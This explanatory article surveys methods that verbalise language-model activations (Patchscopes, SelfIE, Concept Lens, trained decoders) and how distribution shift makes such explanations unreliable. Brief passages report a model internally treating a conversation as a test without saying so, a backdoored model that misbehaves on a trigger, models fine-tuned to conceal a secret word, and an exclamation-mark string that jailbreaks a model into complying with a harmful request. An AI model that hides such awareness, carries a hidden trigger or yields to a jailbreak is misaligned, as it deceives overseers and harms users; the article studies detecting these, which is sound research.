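# Using a language model's own decoder to explain its internal activations in words, and how distribution shift makes the explanations unreliable

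## What does it mean to put a model's activations into words?

Activation verbalisation is a family of techniques for describing a language model's internal state in ordinary prose. While a language model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. A verbalisation method copies one of these lists into a second run of a language model, usually the same model or a trained copy of it. The second run then writes a sentence or a paragraph about what the list contains. These techniques belong to interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks. Patchscopes, one of the earliest, dates from January 2024, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the family as growing.

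Putting activations into words is useful in practice because it can reveal information that a model holds but does not write down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. For some transcripts, the explanations of its activations described the conversation as a test, although the model's written answer never mentioned one. Nobody can check such an explanation against a known answer, so it matters a great deal whether the explanation comes from the activation at all.

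### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "United Kingdom". The model uses the last token's vector at the final layer to produce an output token, here "is", and adds it to the input. It repeats this process to write sentences and whole documents.

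Each layer has two parts. An attention module gathers information from the tokens that came before. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats each token position separately, transforms what has arrived and often retrieves stored facts. Neither part overwrites the vector; both add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling) in this form:

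h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output at layer ℓ + MLP output at layer ℓ

By this equation, h(ℓ) is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers have added to it so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. The description of it as a channel that all layers read from and write to comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Strictly speaking, any number computed inside a network is an activation, but researchers who verbalise activations mostly use the word for the residual stream vector at one layer for one token.

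An activation vector can represent much more than the word at its position. The embedding of "Wales" is the same in every sentence, but after some layers, the vector for "Wales" in the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" contains enough information to describe a particular woman. The vectors are also large. In GPT-3, the running example in *LoRA* (2021) by Hu, Shen and colleagues, each one has 12,288 entries, so a text of a hundred tokens produces more than 1.2 million numbers at every layer.

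A vector has a direction and a length. The length, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5, and (6, 8) points the same way with norm 10. Interpretability researchers look for meaning mostly in the direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations. On this view, how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's output towards the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Reading single entries helps little, because nothing in the residual stream's arithmetic makes one entry a natural unit. Models also seem to store more concepts than a vector has entries, so many concepts share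 each entry.

An activation's norm, or length, matters because when two vectors are added, a much longer one largely determines the sum. Researchers who move activations from place to place therefore often fix the length first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to norm 1 and then multiply it by a constant. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) rescales each activation to the norm of the vector already at its destination.

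At the top of the stack the model has to turn its last vector into a choice of token. It multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and gets one score per token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p = softmax(W h)

Here W is the unembedding matrix and h is the final vector. The output has one probability for each token in the vocabulary, and most of them are tiny. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives vocabulary sizes from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to more than 250,000 in BLOOM.

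Multiplying by the unembedding matrix is simple. The layers before it do the harder part, shaping the vector until a sensible next token scores highest. The later layers, the unembedding matrix and the loop that feeds each token back into the model form a decoder that turns vectors into prose. Every language model has one because it needs it to produce its own output. Verbalisation methods reuse this decoder by inserting an activation from one run into the middle of another and letting the remaining layers continue from there.

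### Older ways to read an activation

The oldest tool in common use is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Researchers run the model on labelled texts, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, record the activations, and train the classifier to predict the label from them. If it also gets new texts right, the activations contain recoverable information about the label. Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe a simple linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave on a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing), even though the examples used to construct it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

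But a researcher has to think of the property first. A probe for sentiment detects only sentiment, and every further question needs new labels and a new probe. A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang, whose check the survey describes, trained probes on randomly assigned labels. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its score comes from its own capacity, and more powerful probes are more prone to this. A decoder that is a full language model is extremely powerful and has a large store of knowledge about the world, so this concern applies to it even more strongly.

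The logit lens (2020) needs no labels. It applies the unembedding matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, as though the model had stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In an example from the survey, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B. The token C enters the top twenty at layer 6 and ranks first by the end. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned matrix and offset for each layer, which translate the vector into the form the last layer would have given it. They fit the matrix and offset so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This removes much of the logit lens's unreliability, which is worst in early layers.

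Both lenses produce a ranking of single tokens. A word like "photoperiodism" may be split across several tokens, so someone who sees "photo" at the top of the list cannot tell whether the vector concerns plants and daylight or a camera. Barez and colleagues use this example to criticize the Jacobian lens, a related 2026 method that ranks tokens by how strongly the activation promotes them in later output, but the problem affects all three lenses. The tuned lens may also miss intermediate steps, because it learns to reproduce the model's eventual prediction and so shows what the model is about to output.

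Sparse autoencoders attempt a full inventory. An autoencoder is a network that compresses or recodes its input and then rebuilds the input from the code. The sparse kind learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the vector has entries, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Its training objective has two terms:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

D is the dictionary and z the list of weights. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction of the activation h, the second penalizes large weights and so drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method needs no labels, and many of the resulting entries respond to a single recognisable concept. But each entry is a numbered direction without a name, so a person or another language model must work out its meaning from the texts that activate it most, which can be difficult. Fraser-Taliente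 and colleagues add that the dictionary can have unexpected gaps. They object to both lenses and sparse autoencoders because each expresses an activation as a weighted sum of items from a fixed set, tokens for lenses and dictionary entries for autoencoders.

### What free text adds

A sentence can state how things are related, which a list of weighted items cannot do. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained suggested that the model was representing the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. This led them to search the training data, where they found malformed examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A lens could have ranked "Russian" highly, but it would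 not have connected the word to a guess about the user, and a probe for that guess would have required someone to suspect it beforehand.

Free text also makes it easy to change the question. Karvonen and colleagues train one decoder to take activations together with any question in plain English, so a user can ask about sentiment and then about a hidden instruction by typing a different sentence. Older methods return class probabilities or likely tokens, which somebody still has to turn into an explanation, as Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Patchscopes*.

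Putting activations into words introduces a new kind of error. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes explanations that omit information specific to the source text from explanations that add plausible details the activation does not support. It lists the decoder's own expectations as a language model among the possible causes, since a model trained to continue text plausibly will do so whether or not the activation contains the relevant information. Verbal descriptions can also be less accurate than simpler methods. In work by Chalnev that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reviews, linear probes classified activations better than a decoder that described them in words. When the question is fixed and labels exist, a probe may be the better tool, and its error rate is much easier to measure than that of a written explanation.

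### Explained model and decoder model

All these methods involve two roles, the explained model and the decoder model. The explained model processes some text, and researchers record one of its activation vectors, at one layer for one token. The decoder model receives that vector and writes the explanation. The transfer is called injection, or patching. At a chosen layer and token position of the decoder's run, software replaces the existing vector with the recorded one, or adds the recorded one to it. The position usually belongs to a placeholder token in an inspection prompt, a short text such as "Tell me facts about X", where X is the placeholder. Terminology differs between papers. For example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use "target model" for the decoder, while Karvonen and colleagues use it for the explained model.

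In the simplest arrangement, one model both produces the activation vector and explains it. The two runs use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in the prompt and the place of the vector. This is the main setting of Patchscopes, and it requires no further training.

Often the decoder is instead a fine-tuned copy of the explained model, meaning a copy trained further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. LoRA, a method from Hu and colleagues, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside each selected weight matrix W₀, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For GPT-3, this cuts the file stored for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Karvonen and colleagues made their decoders by training these added matrices, called a LoRA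 adapter. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, the training took ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor or the equivalent.

The decoder can also be a different model from the one being explained. Its vectors may then have a different number of dimensions, and their directions may have different meanings, so the explained model's activations have to be converted before the decoder can use them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) proposes a single shared decoder, with a small converter trained for each explained model and layer. A stronger model could then describe a weaker one, or one decoder could serve many models.

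In the remaining arrangement, which matters most for safety audits, the explained model is fine-tuned after the decoder has been trained. An auditor might train a decoder on the original model's activations, then use it on a later version to find out what the fine-tuning added. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models that had learned to conceal a secret word, and they trained their decoder without activations from any fine-tuned model.

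### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained to handle and the inputs it actually receives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered it when they set up their decoder, which began as an exact copy of the explained model. They took an activation from a middle-to-late layer and inserted it at the bottom of the copy, where a token's embedding normally goes, and the copy wrote nonsense. The information in the vector was intact, but the copy's first layer had only ever received embeddings, and this vector carried the accumulated output of many layers. They had to train the copy on pairs of activations and text summaries before it could write usable explanations.

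Distribution shift takes a different form in each arrangement. A model that explains its own activations without extra training may receive a vector from the wrong layer, or one whose length is unusual for the layer where it is inserted. A copy trained to explain activations can handle the kinds in its training set but may fail on others. Two different models use different coordinates for their activations, and if the explained model is fine-tuned, its activations can drift away from those its decoder was trained on.

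Readers will discard a description that is nonsense. But a vector that is only somewhat unfamiliar to the decoder may lead it to write a fluent, specific and false description, and readers couldn't tell from the wording that it was false.

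## How does injecting an activation into another prompt produce an explanation?

Patchscopes, the method of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, relies on an inspection prompt worded so that its natural continuation depends on what is at the placeholder. What the model writes after the injection can then serve as an explanation of the activation.

### One injection, step by step

Ghandeharioun and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a model that reads "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…". They want to know whether the activation for "It" indicates by the fourth layer what the pronoun refers to.

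1. Run the explained model on this source prompt and record the activation for "It" at layer 4.
2. Convert the activation if the decoder model needs it in another form. Here the decoder is the same model, so the activation stays as it is.
3. Start a second run on the inspection prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" and go as far as the layer chosen for the injection.
4. At that layer, replace the vector for "?" with the recorded activation.
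5. Let the remaining layers finish and generate text in the usual way.

In the inspection prompt, an arrow and a copy follow each item, so a model that continues the pattern copies whatever is in the last position. If the word "dog" were there, the model would write "dog". With the activation for "It" there instead, it writes "Patchscopes", the name of the method. The embedding of "It" is the same in every sentence and could not have had this effect, so the first four layers must have added the information.

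In step 5, the layers above the injection transform the vector at the placeholder's position, and their attention modules copy information from there to the positions where the model generates new tokens. The vector stays in place during generation, so it can influence every word of the explanation. This second run does not include the source prompt.

### The five settings

An activation has an address, made up of the source prompt S, the token position i, the explained model M and the layer ℓ. The injection also needs a destination. With bars and asterisks for the second run, Ghandeharioun and colleagues write the operation in essentially this form:

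h̄(ℓ\*, i\*) ← f(h(ℓ, i))

The vector at layer ℓ\* and position i\* of the second run gives way to the recorded activation, after a function f has converted it. Five settings define a Patchscope:

| Symbol | Setting | In the example above |
|---|---|---|
| T | Inspection prompt (the paper's "target prompt") | The copying pattern |
| i\* | Position in T that receives the activation | The token "?" |
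| f | Mapping function that converts the activation | Identity, f(h) = h |
| M\* | Decoder model (the paper's "target model") | The same model, M\* = M |
| ℓ\* | Layer of M\* where the injection happens | The layer the activation came from |

Changing the prompt T changes what a researcher can test. "The capital of X is" tests whether a country's capital can be recovered from its activation, and "Tell me facts about X" tests whether the model has identified the person or thing at all. Changing M\* allows a larger model to do the explaining. The choice of layer ℓ\* strongly affects whether the decoder can use the vector.

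### Lenses as special cases

The logit lens is a Patchscope with f as the identity and ℓ\* as the final layer. The activation jumps straight to the top of the stack, where only the unembedding matrix remains. No later layer is left to combine it with the other tokens, so the inspection prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens has the same destination but uses f(h) = Ah + b. For their comparison, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted A and b by linear regression, choosing the values that minimise

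Σ ‖A h(ℓ) + b − h(L)‖²

over many passages, where h(L) is the vector that the model itself arrived at in its last layer. Some experiments that only switch parts of a model off also fit the scheme. They inject a vector of zeros, which amounts to f(h) = 0.

Both lenses skip the layers between ℓ and the top. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used those layers to test how many tokens ahead a single activation can predict. When GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, reads "Madison Square Garden is located in", it continues with "New York City". They injected the activation for "in" at the same layer into the last token of an unrelated stock phrase, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If the model then wrote "New York City", the activation must have held information about several coming tokens. In the terms above, M\* = M, ℓ\* = ℓ and T is the stock phrase.

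Stock phrases worked poorly, so Pal and colleagues also trained a prompt made of ten vectors instead of words, with a separate set for each of the model's 28 layers. They froze the model's weights and adjusted only these vectors until the model's predictions after the injection came as close as possible to its predictions in the original context. On 1,000 test tokens, the model identified the token after next more than 48% of the time with the trained prompt, against 20.1% for a simple table of which word tends to follow which. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. At layer 14, the stock phrases did worse than the trained prompt for every type of token, although the activations were the same. For lowercase words preceded by a space, for example, accuracy was 19.2% with the stock phrases and 51.9% with the trained prompt.

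### "Alexander the Great", layer by layer

Patchscopes can also show how a model's interpretation of a name changes from layer to layer. In one example, the source prompt is "Alexander the Great" and the explained model is Pythia 12B. The inspection prompt gives short descriptions of Syria (a country), Leonardo DiCaprio (an actor) and Samsung (an electronics company), then ends with a bare "x". A model that follows the pattern describes whatever "x" stands for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation for the last token, "Great", at successive layers and injected each one at "x", in the layer it came from.

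| Layer | What the decoder wrote | What it seems to describe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Britain: Country in the European Union" | "Great" read as the start of Great Britain |
| 2 | "Wall Street Crash of 1929: Financial crisis in the United States" | The crash that began the Great Depression |
| 3 | "Wall Street Bubble: The Great Depression" | The Depression itself |
| 4 | "Wall Street: Wall Street in New York City" | Still the Depression, loosely |
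| 5 | "Ancient Greek ruler, and the first to rule all …" | Alexander |

At layer 1 the activation is still close to the embedding of "Great", and the decoder completes it with a familiar phrase. Attention then adds information from the preceding tokens, first "the" and later "Alexander", and by layer 5 the description fits the whole name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues assigned these interpretations by hand.

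The decoder supplied Britain and the European Union in the early rows because it had to describe something called Great and had little other information. The source text mentions neither, so these rows do not mean that Pythia "thought of" Britain while reading about Alexander. The last row also exaggerates, since the full sentence says Alexander ruled all of the known world. The wording doesn't show whether the exaggeration was in the activation or came from the decoder.

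A larger test used 400 names, the 200 most and 200 least popular in a question-answering dataset, and measured the word overlap between Vicuna 13B's descriptions and Wikipedia's. Overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for rare names throughout. Part of the decline may be due to what Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. If the injection happens at layer 8, the first seven layers have already processed the letter "x", and later tokens can still attend to it in those layers. For "Paris Hilton", the decoder's output changed across layers from a description of a hotel chain to one of the television personality, and from layer 7 onwards it was text like "Placeholder for a variable or concept".

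### What a successful patch proves

The injected activation is the only information from the source text that enters the run. If the output contains something specific to that text, and the decoder would not have written it anyway, the activation must have carried enough information to produce it. A successful patch therefore shows that this information can be decoded from the activation with the help of the layers above the injection.

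The explanation may include information that the activation did not hold. Suppose the inspection prompt is "The largest city in x", the vector injected at x comes from the last token of "United States", and the decoder writes "New York City". The vector may already have contained the city's name, or it may only have identified the country, with the decoder looking up the city as it would for the typed words "United States". The output is the same in both cases. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the injection can add information.

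The explanation also doesn't prove that the explained model uses the information. For example, the source text may mention the United States in a report on a football match, to which the country's largest city is irrelevant. To find out whether a model relies on something in an activation, a researcher has to change the activation in the original run and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

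A failed patch is even weaker evidence, because the prompt may miss information that the activation contains. In *Future Lens*, the stock phrases often missed what a trained prompt recovered from the same vector. The decoder's learned associations can also override the information in the vector. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took the activation for "broccoli" from a text that called it purple, injected it and asked whether the item was green or purple. The decoder answered green, the colour that appears with broccoli far more often in its training data. Barez and colleagues also note that, because the decoder was not trained to explain injected vectors, such a vector can push the decoder's own activations outside their usual range, so that details come out distorted or go missing.

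### Three experiments from 2024

The same-model experiments in the Patchscopes paper used GPT-J, Pythia, Vicuna and Llama 2, which are old and small by current standards. They showed that the method could compete with lenses and probes, although each comparison gave the method some advantage.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how early in a model an activation is enough to predict the model's own next token. On 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, they compared the logit lens, a tuned lens fitted on 10,000 further passages, and the copying prompt, which they call a token-identity prompt. From layer 10 upwards, the copying prompt agreed with the model's final choice more often than either lens in all four models, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, all three methods did poorly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. The result held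 for Llama 2 with five different sets of random tokens in the prompt.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the copying prompt has an advantage over the lenses because it passes the activation through all the remaining layers, which the lenses skip. A good score at layer 15 therefore shows that the remaining layers can predict the model's next token from this one vector without the original text, not that the model has settled on that token by layer 15. For most passages, they could do this from a surprisingly early layer.

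In the second experiment, the decoder had to retrieve facts about a subject, such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. The subject's last token supplied the activation, taken from sentences found in Wikipedia text, and the inspection prompt stated the relation, as in "The official currency of x". The alternative was a probe trained on labelled examples for each layer. There were 12 tasks and 1,453 examples, all on GPT-J. The Patchscope did significantly better on six tasks, about equally well on five, and worse on one. These are some of the scores, averaged over the layers that supplied the activation:

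| Task | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Food's country of origin or similar pairing | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Substance's phase (such as solid or liquid) | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Sport a person plays professionally | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category an object belongs to | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The difference for sports was not significant. The probes had little training data, because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. The scoring was also lenient towards the Patchscope. Its answer counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens for at least one choice of injection layer, so it had as many attempts as the model has layers, while the probe had one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also kept only the facts that GPT-J could already complete in ordinary text. The decoder could therefore already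 produce every answer, and the activation may have had to convey only the subject's name. They take this into account in their conclusion, saying that the attribute need not be explicitly encoded.

The probe outperformed the Patchscope almost only on activations from late layers, where the vector has shifted towards predicting the next token and the subject's properties are harder to extract.

In the third experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to repair faulty reasoning. Models sometimes know two facts and still fail to combine them. For example, answering "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script" requires identifying Microsoft and then Satya Nadella. The researchers took the activation at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and injected it at the end of "The current CEO of", so that the model could start the second step from the result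 of the first. Vicuna 13B answered 50% of such questions correctly with the injection, 19.57% without it, and 35.71% when told to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).

These percentages come from very little data. Only 46 of 1,104 questions met the condition that Vicuna could answer each step on its own, so 50% means 23 questions. The chain-of-thought figure cannot be a share of 46, since 16 correct answers would be 34.78% and 17 would be 36.96%. A question counted as solved if any combination of source and injection layer worked. The chain-of-thought answers had to fit into 20 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for steps. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also knew where each question divides, and they call the repair an illustration rather than a general method. The results do support the narrow claim that the activation at the end of the first phrase often carries the intermediate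 answer in a form that later layers can use.

### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a very similar method, *SelfIE*, at the same time. Because a chat model can summarise a user's message, they wrote a prompt with a placeholder in place of the message and began the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They repeated the placeholder five times and replaced all five vectors with the same activation. SelfIE gives the decoder an instruction, whereas most of the Patchscopes experiments on names give it a few examples of a pattern to continue.

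The injection point also differs. SelfIE always injects at layer 3, whichever layer the activation came from, so nearly all of the model's layers can process it. Chen and colleagues expected this to work because each layer adds to the same residual stream, which might give all layers a roughly common format. In their tests on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, injecting before layer 20 generally gave better answers than injecting later.

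SelfIE also comes with a check on each word. A decoder that has correctly written "Mount Everest" may go on to call it a popular tourist attraction, simply because such sentences often continue that way. Chen and colleagues therefore compute

relevancy of word t = P(t | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(t | prompt, earlier words)

The second probability comes from a run with the placeholder left in place. "Everest" scores high if it is likely only when the activation is injected. "Attraction" scores low because the words before it make it likely either way. A high-scoring word depends on the injected activation but can still be false.

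Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on 3,400 passages from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. Each passage described objects and actions, and SelfIE had to say which of two states an object was in at the end, given only the activation for the object's last mention. It was right in 60 to 80% of cases, and more often when the activation came from a higher layer. A probe needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are faithful, but guessing would be right about half the time, so the result shows that the explanations capture some information about the object.

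Smaller versions of Llama 2 did worse, mostly because they more often ignored the instruction to choose one of two options. The 7-billion-parameter version ignored it in 27.17% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter version in 3.84%. Among the answers that followed the instruction, accuracy was similar. So a poor explanation may come from a decoder that can't follow instructions, even when the activation is readable.

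Most of the paper's example explanations have no known answer to compare with. In one example, a string of exclamation marks gets the model to comply with a harmful request, and SelfIE's descriptions suggest that the model first represents urgency and later a user in crisis. This is plausible, but the descriptions alone are not enough to tell whether it is correct.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether the model uses what SelfIE describes when they edited its weights. They gave the model 100 new moral dilemmas with an instruction to rank humans above aliens, and it always put humans first. They then used SelfIE's descriptions to choose one activation, and retrained layer 6 to produce a vector that SelfIE describes in terms of equality. After the edit, 96% of the answers treated both species equally, compared with 1% after a similar edit with a randomly chosen activation and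 target. The description pointed to something that affects the model's behaviour, at least in this case. But the control changed both the activation and the target, so it is unclear which choice mattered.

### After 2024

Researchers have since moved towards decoders trained for the purpose, as Karvonen and colleagues and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, partly because untrained injection gives unstable results. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports results from running Patchscopes on Llama 3 with the same data and two ways of scheduling the computation. The average score over six sets of results was 0.38 when the jobs ran in parallel on separate processors and 0.49 when they ran one after another. A difference of that size could easily reverse a comparison with another method.

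Patchscopes is still used to study how models process facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses the Syria, DiCaprio and Samsung prompt to read activations from two-step questions, repeating each reading three times.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) present Concept Lens, which uses a frozen model to propose phrases and then scores each phrase against the activation, rather than accepting the model's free text as the answer. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B reads a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, cut off just before "event horizon". To complete the sentence, the model presumably needs the concept "black hole". The Jacobian lens finds only the first token, "black", at rank 8.

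Concept Lens gives the model the source sentence and asks it to complete a concept that begins with "black", and does the same for other high-ranking tokens. This yields a list of candidates. To get a vector for each candidate C, it puts the phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to keep the concept in mind and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations over the sentence about Paris still carry traces of the concept, and Concept Lens combines them:

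v(C) = Σ α(t) · (h(t, C) − μ(t))

Here h(t, C) is the activation at position t of that sentence, μ(t) is the usual background at that position, and the weights α(t) add up to one. After adjusting v(C) to the layer in question, the method ranks the candidates by

cos( N(J v(C)), N(J h) )

where h is the activation to be explained, J is the Jacobian lens's matrix for that layer, and N is the rescaling that the model applies before its unembedding matrix. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Ordinary tokens compete in the same ranking, and how fluent a phrase sounds to the model has no influence on its score.

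Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each with a hidden intermediate concept, and five models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The concept ranked in the top ten at some middle layer in 36.6% of cases with the Jacobian lens and in 54.5% with R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers. Template Lens, which picks from a fixed list of concepts, reached only 21.7%, mainly because its list contained about a quarter of the answers. When the researchers manually added the right concept to the candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8% of cases. So its scoring works well, and it fails mostly because the model doesn't generate the right phrase as a candidate.

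The step that proposes candidates sees the source text, so a good candidate may come from the text alone and not the activation. To address this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and swapped in the activation from a paired prompt, and the ranking shifted to the paired concept. They also tested whether the model uses these concepts by removing one concept's vector in the original run and adding another's. The new concept's answer entered the top ten in 27.6 to 60.9% of trials, depending on the model and lens, and in under 5% with random vectors of matching size.

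In one case, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one consistent and one with contradictory statements. Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory one. Gong and colleagues caution that ground truth is a problem even for their main test, because a model may reach "event horizon" without ever representing "black hole". Concept Lens returns a ranked list of phrases, so it can't state how the phrases are related, as a full sentence could.

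## Why can an injected activation be something the decoder cannot read properly?

A decoder may be unable to read an injected activation properly even when it has the same weights as the model being explained, because a language model never learns to read activations in general. During training, each layer receives only the vectors that the layers below it produce, in the same position and context where they were produced. An injected vector comes from a different layer, position or context. Barez and colleagues list the resulting distortion as a key limitation of Patchscopes.

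The vector may come from the wrong layer, have the wrong length, or be injected at a position or into a prompt where nothing like it normally occurs. It may also be a vector that no run of the model would produce. Several of these problems usually occur together, and few experiments separate them.

### Layers with different formats

The logit lens is the simplest case of the layer problem. It applies the unembedding matrix to vectors from intermediate layers, but the model applies that matrix only to the final vector, and nothing in training made the vector at layer 6, for example, suitable for it.

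As a toy example, suppose activations have two entries. At the last layer, the first entry measures "Paris" and the second "London", but at layer 6 the order is reversed. A layer-6 activation of (5, 1) then represents London, but the logit lens scores Paris 5 and London 1. The tuned lens would learn a matrix that swaps the entries, giving (1, 5), so London correctly scores higher.

Real layers differ less than this because each one adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so neighbouring layers share most of their content. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained a single converter on activations from the middle half of a model's layers, for example layers 7 to 20 of 28. It worked for all of these layers without any information about which one a vector came from. The earliest and latest layers are harder to read.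 Barez and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its output is noisy below that range, and above it the lens shows little beyond the model's next output.

A researcher can avoid the mismatch by injecting each activation into the layer it came from, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did with "Alexander the Great", although this risks placeholder contamination when that layer is late. Injecting at an early layer mostly prevents contamination and leaves more layers to interpret the vector, but it brings back the mismatch when, for example, a vector from layer 20 enters at layer 3. An untrained decoder is therefore subject to one problem or the other.

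### Length

In Llama, Qwen and most other current models, each attention module and MLP reads a copy of the vector rescaled to a standard length, then adds its output to the original vector. The original length therefore determines how much the later layers can change the vector.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that vectors at some layer have length 5 and the next module adds a vector of length 1. The addition can turn the vector by up to about 11.5 degrees. If the injected vector has length 100, the same addition can turn it by at most 0.6 degrees, so the decoder's layers barely change its direction. If the injected vector has length 0.5, the first vector added to it is twice as long as it is.

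In experiments by Kharlapenko and colleagues in 2024, summarised by Pepper and colleagues, different vectors needed scaling to different lengths, and most produced accurate descriptions only within a narrow range of lengths.

### The placeholder's position and the prompt around it

The first layer is an extreme case. In ordinary use it receives only token embeddings, one for each token in the vocabulary (some models also add position information). An activation from a deep layer almost certainly matches none of them, however it is rescaled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got nonsense when they injected deep-layer activations there before training their decoder.

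In higher layers, an activation normally fits the tokens that come before it. In the first Patchscopes example, the activation for "It" came from a sentence about a tool but followed a list of cats, numbers and greetings in the inspection prompt, so the decoder had to process information from a sentence that was not in the prompt.

The wording of the prompt also matters, as the poor results of the stock phrases in *Future Lens* showed. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models scored close to chance on seven yes-or-no classification tasks with injected activations. They suspect that the models could have done the tasks but were sensitive to the format of the prompt. If so, a poor score is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

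### Vectors that no run produces

Researchers often want to explain vectors that are not activations, such as the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder or the output of a single MLP. Pepper and colleagues, for example, recorded activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]", covering 49,637 Wikipedia topics, and subtracted the average from each. The resulting vectors are specific to their topics, but they lack the part that all the activations share, which has always been present in the vectors the decoder's layers receive.

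Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied whether altering activations pushes networks into states they never reach naturally. In their simplest argument, all the natural activations of some class lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that mixing entries in this way eventually produces a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

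They then examined three common interventions on real models. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third swaps only the part of an activation that a trained method has linked to a particular variable. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones, even when the model behaved as the researchers had predicted.

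Such a difference may be harmless. A change δ to an activation h doesn't affect the output of the next weight matrix W if Wδ = 0, because then W(h + δ) = Wh. But a change can also activate parts of a network that are otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural class A examples activate unit 1 or unit 2, and class B examples activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B example changes the answer to A, as intended. For one of the two B examples, however, the answer changes because unit 3 becomes active, which never happens for a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

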